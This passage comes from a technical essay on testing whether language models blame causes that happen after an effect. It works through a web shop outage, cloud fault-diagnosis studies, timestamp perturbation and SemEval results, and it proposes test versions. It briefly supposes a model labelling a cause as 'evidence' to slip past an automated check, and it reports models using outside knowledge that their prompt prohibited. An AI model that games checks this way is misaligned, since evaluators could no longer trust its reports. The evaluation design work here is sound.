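Mirza gives this explanation for a similar case. A newspaper reported that analysts questioned the impact of a retirement package because few jobs would be eliminated. The analysts were responding to what they already knew or believed about the jobs, not to the later event. Such cases were rare in the news articles Mirza studied. Of 103 causal links that also had a marked time order, the cause came before the effect in 85 and after it in six. The other 12 had some other relation, such as happening at the same time.

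The reply works less well for another example from Ning and colleagues, in which shares "finished at ¥67 before the market closed". The annotators marked the closing as the cause. But "finished" means that ¥67 was the last price before the close, so the sentence may not describe a cause and an effect. Ning and colleagues conclude that the field needs a better definition of an event.

The engineer's theory would still lack evidence if someone argued that the shop had scheduled the 12:20 save that morning, so its cause came well before 12:17. A record would have to show that the schedule existed before the slowdown, and something would have to connect the schedule to the slow orders, such as a program that clears the cache shortly before each save. The six records contain neither, and a server doesn't slow down merely because somebody has planned a save. If there were evidence of both, the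 answer should name the schedule or the clearing of the cache as the cause, with its own time, and not the save.

### Effects that continue or feed back

A later event can't start an effect, but it can prolong it or make it worse. The check must therefore identify which part of the effect the claim is about. "The save slowed the orders at 12:17" fails, but "The save kept orders slow after 12:20" passes because it concerns a later period, even though no record supports it.

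The missing response times could test the second claim. If they had started to fall by 12:19 and rose again at 12:22, the second rise would be a separate effect with its own start time. If they stayed at the same level throughout, the save might have delayed the recovery, but the timing alone couldn't show that.

In a feedback loop, two things seem to cause each other. Full memory slows orders, and slow orders might lead customers to reload the page, which fills the memory further. The order rule still works if the answer divides the loop into dated events, because each cause then comes before its effect. In this example, the memory filled at 12:15, orders slowed at 12:17, customers reloaded at 12:18, and the memory filled further at 12:19.

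Tests that use general statements without dates can understate a model's ability to reject causes that come after the event. In *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025), models judged about half of all reversed pairs of causes and effects to be causal, but the paper notes that some pairs can be causal in both directions if the wording changes slightly.

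Dates don't help to order some processes, such as reactions between proteins, which may overlap, continue without end or recur in extremely short cycles. In *This before That*, Hahn-Powell, Bell and colleagues (2016) therefore define A as preceding B if and only if B needs the output of A to succeed. Two annotators agreed well when applying this definition (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the best program reached an F1 score of only 46 out of 100.

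Using this definition depends mostly on knowing the mechanism. It could help with a computer process that repeats thousands of times a second, if someone knows which step needs the output of which. But it can't replace comparing times in an ordinary incident, where a cause may be one of several events that could have had the same effect.

### Later events as consequences or evidence

An answer may mention events after 12:17 as long as it doesn't present them as the cause of the slowdown. The engineer's message at 12:31 was a result of the slow orders. The replay test was evidence about the 11:58 change, so the check should compare 11:58 with 12:17 and ignore the time of the test.

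A program can easily confuse the two because people use the same words for causes and for reasons to believe something. Consider this sentence:

> The 11:58 change was to blame because a replay test reproduced the slowdown.

The word "because" here introduces the evidence for the claim, not the cause of the slowdown. A program that treats every "because" as a causal link would pair the test with the slowdown and reject a correct answer, since the test came later. A required field that labels each event as *cause*, *consequence* or *evidence* avoids this. The program then applies the order rule only to pairs of causes and consequences.

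The field also creates a new way for the model to pass the check wrongly, because it could label the save as evidence but still describe it as a cause in the text. The program can catch some of these cases by looking for causal verbs near every event labelled as evidence. A person should read the rest, because a sentence like "Orders were slow, and a background save was running" suggests a cause without using a causal word.

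## Testing whether models respect the order of cause and effect

An automatic order check is worth building only if models name later events as causes often enough to matter. The audit of sensor data found almost no *order errors*, meaning causal claims that break the order rule, but the models rarely had a later event they could have named. Researchers have tested for these errors more directly by grading explanations of computer faults, changing the times on records, rearranging the records, and having models choose causes from news articles.

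### Grading explanations of computer faults

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* used a model judge to look for order errors in about 3,000 explanations from six open models with 3 to 104 billion parameters. The models had to find the causes of faults in two cloud systems. For each of 300 faults, a model received alerts from logs, measurements and records of requests, and had access to a map of how the system's parts depend on each other. It then ranked three possible faults by likelihood and justified each one.

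In some runs, the model received all the information at once and had to answer immediately. In others, it looked up information one step at a time, or made a plan first and revised it as it went. The researchers also varied the layout of the information and withheld some types of alert, which brought the total to 48,000 runs and 228 days of computing time.

At best, a model's three suggestions included the right component and type of fault 36 percent of the time on the smaller system and 9 percent on the larger one. In *Grounded or Guessing?*, a thesis on the same experiments, Riddell (2026) distinguishes this kind of analysis from debugging, which often reruns the software to reproduce a fault. The models therefore had nothing like the replay test in R6 and had to rely on timing, the content of the alerts and the map.

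GPT-5 checked 3,073 of the models' reasoning records for 16 kinds of failure. Its instructions define one of these, temporal misordering, as blaming an event that came after the effect, or otherwise contradicting the order of the alerts. In the example given, a model blames a background save that starts at 12:20 for memory and input/output problems that began at 12:15. The web shop's background save and memory alarm are also at 12:20 and 12:15, respectively.

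Order errors belong to the group of four failures with the highest average frequency, along with fabricated evidence, insufficient evidence and unsupported causes. The University of Waterloo's project summary, *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, reports that fabricated evidence and insufficient evidence were the most common failures, so the group's average is a poor guide to how common order errors are by themselves. Order errors were more common in the Qwen models than in the others.

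The judge's instructions could also distort the count. If the judge found that a suggested fault rested on an invented alert, it skipped the remaining checks, including the order check. Invented alerts were common, so this could hide many order errors. The instructions could also produce false order errors, because they told the judge to compare the cause with the *earliest* effect. A judge that followed them literally would mark "The save kept orders slow after 12:20" as an order error, although the claim's timing is possible.

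Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the judged records and reported a kappa of 0.92, which is very high agreement. Thirty records are too few to show how reliably the judge detects any one of the 16 types of failure, especially a rare one.

The researchers recommend adding "temporal ordering validators" to systems that diagnose faults, but they didn't test one. Their results also suggest that such a check would leave bigger problems untouched. The failures most clearly linked to wrong answers were:

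- settling on one explanation too early;
- repeating steps without making progress;
- choosing evidence arbitrarily;
- keeping a belief after new evidence contradicted it.

When the judge found one of these, a correct answer was at least 15 percentage points less likely.

Order errors may look less harmful than they are because of how the researchers counted correct answers. Suppose a model suggests the 11:58 change first, the background save second and a network fault third. The researchers would count this answer as correct, because one of the three suggestions is right, and would also record an order error. They noticed this effect with two other failures, which seemed to make correct answers more likely. They found that models often gave weak second and third suggestions because the task required three.

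### Altering the timestamps

A more controlled test of whether a model uses times is to change only the times and compare its answers. *Put the World Back* did this with 310 questions from two tasks.

The basketball task has 150 questions, each about a different game. The model sees a list of plays with one missing, and a table of the score and each team's chance of winning. The table marks the row where the missing play belongs, and the model chooses the play from four options.

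The news task has 160 questions. The model gets six to eight short news summaries and a list of the times when the events happened, in random order and not matched to the events. It also gets a series of scores that rate recorded events from −10 for conflict to +10 for cooperation. It has to choose the true order of the events from four options.

The researchers prepared four versions of every question:

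- *Real times:* the original dates or game clock.
- *Offsets:* only the distance from a reference point, such as "13 seconds before the missing play".
- *No times:* the researchers deleted all of them.
- *False times:* each event got a time that belonged to something else.

The table gives the share of correct answers. Guessing would score 25 percent.

| Task | Model | Real times | Offsets | No times | False times |
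|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.0% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 88.7% |
| Basketball | GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.3% | 98.7% | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| Basketball | Qwen3.6-35B | 91.3% | 94.0% | 86.0% | 84.0% |
| Basketball | Qwen3.5-9B | 68.0% | 68.0% | 51.3% | 59.3% |
| News | Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.6% | 55.0% | 43.1% | 59.4% |
| News | GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.9% | 40.0% | 12.5% | 31.9% |
| News | Qwen3.6-35B | 29.4% | 23.8% | 28.8% | 25.0% |

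Deleting the times barely affected the three stronger models on the basketball task. The list was already in order and the table marked the right row, so a model could compare the scores on either side of the gap and pick the play that explained the difference. According to a second model's classification of GLM-5.3-Flash's reasoning, this comparison decided the answer in 61 to 66 percent of runs, and knowledge of basketball decided it in another 21 to 25 percent. With the real times, GLM-5.3-Flash used the time between two plays to keep or rule out an option in only 2 percent of runs.

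False times did more damage, but some of the loss may come from the order of the list, because the researchers sorted the plays by their false times and so put them in the wrong order. GLM-5.3-Flash let the mismatch between the plays and the table affect its answer in only 1 percent of runs. In one run, the list had a basket at 4:22 that didn't fit the score in the table. The model wrote that "the score updates might lag" and chose the wrong play.

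On the news task, GLM-5.3-Flash did need the times. Without them it scored 12.5 percent, which is below chance mainly because the test counted missing answers as wrong. In 42 percent of these runs, the model reached its output limit without favouring any option. Guessing in those runs would have raised its score to about 23 percent, so its performance without times was probably around chance.

The models evidently used outside information, although the prompt prohibited it. With the real times, GLM-5.3-Flash decided 46 percent of its runs by recalling when a story had happened and matching it to a date on the list. For example, it recalled that Britain and Australia announced a trade deal on 15 June 2021, and gave that story the listed time on that date. Memory probably also explains why Claude Sonnet 5 still scored 43.1 percent without any times. When the researchers replaced the dates with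 offsets, GLM-5.3-Flash mostly matched the tone of each story to the conflict scores, a method that gave the right answer only 41 percent of the time.

GLM-5.3-Flash used much the same methods with false times as with real ones. It reported a mismatch between the events and the times or scores in 36 percent of runs with false times and 11 percent of runs with real times, so the false times prompted such reports in about 25 more runs per 100. These figures are rough because a second labelling model agreed with the first on only 30 of 36 sampled runs. The errors were fairly hard to notice, since the false dates were off by only about two weeks on average.

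Accuracy alone cannot show whether a model used the clock times in the basketball task. A model that checked every time and a model that ignored them all could both score 97 percent. When the times are false, a model that relies on them should do worse, but a small drop in accuracy could mean either that the model noticed the false times or that it never looked at them. The researchers therefore had to examine the models' reasoning as well as their scores, though a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer.

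None of the news questions requires a causal claim, and none of the basketball questions requires the time between two plays. The study tests whether models can connect events to times. Models need to do this before they can apply the order rule, but one that passes the test could still blame the background save.

### Changing the order of telling

The basketball results suggest that strong models can follow the order of a list when it has no times. This gives the right sequence of events only if the list is chronological. But logs from different machines may be supplied one after another instead of merged by time, and people often describe a problem before the events that led to it. The earlier test with rewritten texts showed that some models are much worse at recognising causal relations when the effect comes first in the text.

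*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* compared two layouts of timestamped alerts. One listed the alerts chronologically, and the other grouped them by the part of the system that reported them, so a cause could appear well after its effect. Most differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. When looking things up step by step, the smallest model, Llama 3.2, did better with the grouped alerts. Command R+ did better with the chronological list. The comparison covers only diagnostic accuracy, so the layout could still have affected how often models blamed later events.

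A test can vary both the times and the layout to separate their effects. In the web shop case, the save could begin at 12:14, before the memory alarm and the slow orders, or at 12:20, after both. The record of the save could come first or last in the list. The table shows how a model would treat the save if it relied on only one kind of information.

| Start of save | Place in the list | Right verdict on timing | Model that relies on times | Model that relies on list order | Model that relies on plausibility |
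|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:14 | first | possible | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 12:14 | last | possible | accepts | rejects | accepts |
| 12:20 | first | ruled out | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 12:20 | last | ruled out | rejects | rejects | accepts |

A model that follows the order of the list would do well on a test that used only the last row. Records usually come in chronological order, so this is an easy mistake to make.

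The post hoc fallacy needs a different test, because the wrongly blamed event comes *before* the effect. A tester could add a record that an employee corrected a spelling mistake on the shop's help page at 12:16. The correction came before the orders slowed, but there is no reason to think it slowed them. If a model blames the correction, it has committed the fallacy without breaking the order rule. In the cloud study, the judge recorded this mistake under invalid inference, along with hasty generalisations and other fallacies, so we can't tell from that label how often models confused sequence with cause.

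### Choosing causes from news documents

SemEval is an annual series of shared tests in language processing. Task 12 in 2026 gave systems a news event, a set of documents and four possible causes of the event, several or none of which could be right. *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Karafyllis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which scored 0.95 out of 1.

Some wrong options involve events that happened after the effect. One question asks why Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 300 million jobs. The bank published the estimate in March 2023, but one option mentions GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced that November. The right answer is that none of the suggested causes is correct. In other questions, the wrong options are old and irrelevant. For example, a question about Ontario's tax on electricity exports to the United States lists the 1901 shooting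 of President McKinley as a possible cause. The overall score combines all these cases, so a model could score very well and still choose causes that came after their effects.

The answers the test counts as correct don't always obey the order rule either. For example, one event is Facebook changing its name to Meta at its annual Connect conference, and the test accepts Mark Zuckerberg introducing Meta at the same conference as a cause. Both describe the same announcement, so neither began before the other, and a strict order check would reject an answer that earns full marks.

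The winning system works in three stages. It first selects documents that seem connected to the event. A language model then analyses each option before choosing. Finally, eight fixed rules correct inconsistent choices. For example:

- If two options have the same wording, the system must accept both or reject both.
- It can't choose "none of the others" together with another option.
- If the same option appears in two questions about the same event, it must get the same verdict in both.

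These rules raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.904 to 0.952, which halved the points it lost, and raised GPT-5.2 from 0.912 to 0.949 and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.907 to 0.943. The rules are logically sound, but they depend on how the test is built. More than a fifth of the questions contain duplicate options, and almost all have related questions. People investigating real incidents don't get that kind of help, so the scores without the rules better indicate how well the models identify causes.

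Karafyllis and colleagues also compared the mistakes of 14 models on their 400 development questions. The models left out correct causes 1,389 times and added wrong ones only 52 times. Even the strongest models did much worse when a question had several correct causes.

| Model | Exactly right, one correct answer | Exactly right, several correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.0% | 52.6% |
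| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.2% | 63.7% |

On 42 of the questions, no model got all the causes right. These questions had 2.4 correct causes on average, but the models chose only 1.2. In 18 cases, they picked one link in a chain of causes and left out the others. In 11, they chose the most recent prior event over the conditions that had made the outcome possible, and in nine they chose a dramatic cause over a less striking one. Karafyllis and colleagues connect the preference for recent events with the post hoc fallacy, citing 2024 work on language models by Joshi and colleagues.

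They suspect that the models learned these habits in training. The scoring also favours short answers. A system gets 1 point for choosing exactly the right causes, half a point for choosing some of them and nothing wrong, and 0 if it includes a wrong cause. Suppose a model is certain that A is a cause and thinks there is a probability *p* that B is one too. The expected scores are:

- A alone: (1 − *p*) + *p*/2 = 1 − *p*/2
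- A and B: *p*

Adding B raises the expected score only if *p* is above two thirds. If *p* is 60 percent, naming A alone has an expected score of 0.7, compared with 0.6 for naming both. The models may not have known the scoring, but their prompt had a similar effect because it required direct support in the documents and causes that were logically sufficient, and one link in a chain often isn't sufficient by itself.

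Naming few causes can also hide order errors. If a model explains the web shop's slow orders with "the cache server's memory was full", it passes the order check without mentioning the 11:58 change, so the answer doesn't show what the model would have concluded about that change.

### Planting a plausible later event

A test for order errors should include a later event that a model might wrongly name as the cause, and should ask the model to assess every possible cause. R4 is suitable because a background save can slow a server down.

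The main test has to leave out the review in R6, since it states the cause and a model could repeat that without comparing any times. The test should also leave out R5 at first, because in that message the engineer blames the save. That leaves R1, R2 and R3 as the basic set. The question is always why orders became slow at 12:17.

| Version | Added to R1, R2 and R3 | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
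| Basic | nothing | The 11:58 change is a possible cause. The records don't establish the cause. |
| Later event | R4: a save starts at 12:20 | The same, and the save can't have started the slowdown. |
| Earlier event | the same save, but at 12:14 | Both the change and the save are possible causes. |
| Irrelevant event | someone corrects a spelling mistake on the help page at 12:20 | The same as for the basic set, with no blame for the correction. |
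| Later event with an opinion | R4 and R5 | The save can't have started the slowdown, although an engineer blamed it. |

The test needs the version with the earlier save because, without it, a model that never considers background saves would seem to respect the order of events. The irrelevant event shows whether simply adding a record changes the answer. In the cloud study, for example, models often did better without the alerts from request records, which seemed to distract them.

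The test could then run as follows:

1. Collect incidents with known times and at least one plausible later event. Make the gap between the events large enough for the cause to fail the interval test even if the clocks are slightly wrong.
2. Write the five versions of each incident and put the records in three different orders: chronological, reversed and random.
3. Ask each question in a new conversation, so that one version can't influence the next. Have the model list every event that might be a cause and call it supported, possible or ruled out.
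4. Repeat the test with a plain "Why did orders become slow?", because a request to rule out causes may itself prompt the model to check the times.
5. Record whether each answer blames the later event for the *start* of the problem. Count claims that it made the problem worse separately.
6. Have people read a sample of the answers, including some that seem to contain no order errors.

A program already has the times in these records and can use them to order the events, so a judge only has to decide whether the answer presents the save as a cause. This is easy when the model gives a verdict for each event, but harder when it answers in ordinary prose.

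The first measure is the *order error rate*, the share of answers that treat the save as a possible or actual cause when it began at 12:20. The second is how far that share falls when the start of the save moves from 12:14 to 12:20. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Model | Accepts the save at 12:14 | Accepts the save at 12:20 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 75 points |
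| B | 85% | 70% | 15 points |
| C | 6% | 5% | 1 point |

Models A and C have the same order error rate, but only A's answers show that it takes the time into account, because it usually accepts the save when the timing is possible. C hardly ever names the save, so its low error rate is almost no evidence of whether it uses the times. B mostly judges by how plausible the explanation sounds.

The test needs many different incidents. An error rate of 5 percent on 100 incidents has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and even a model with no errors in 100 could have a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Asking about the web shop 100 times would measure the error rate for only that incident. With 100 incidents, five versions and three orders, each model has to give 1,500 answers.

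The exact web shop records are also a poor choice for a real test. The cloud study's published example of a background save has the same two times, so a model may have been trained on it and learned the right answer. Changing the times and the type of equipment would help. Some incidents should come from outside computing, such as a delivery delay and a road closure that began after it.

Harder versions can make the times more difficult to compare. The cache server might record the start of the save as 10:20 in Coordinated Universal Time, while the other machines use local time, two hours ahead. A model that compares only the digits would place the save before the 11:58 change. The records must state both time zones, or the model cannot determine the right order.

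The test should also check for the opposite mistake, which is rejecting good evidence because it was written after the event. Here the model gets R1, R2, R3 and R6, and a good answer uses the review (R6) to identify the cause. A model that ignores R6 because of its date could still score perfectly on the planted save.
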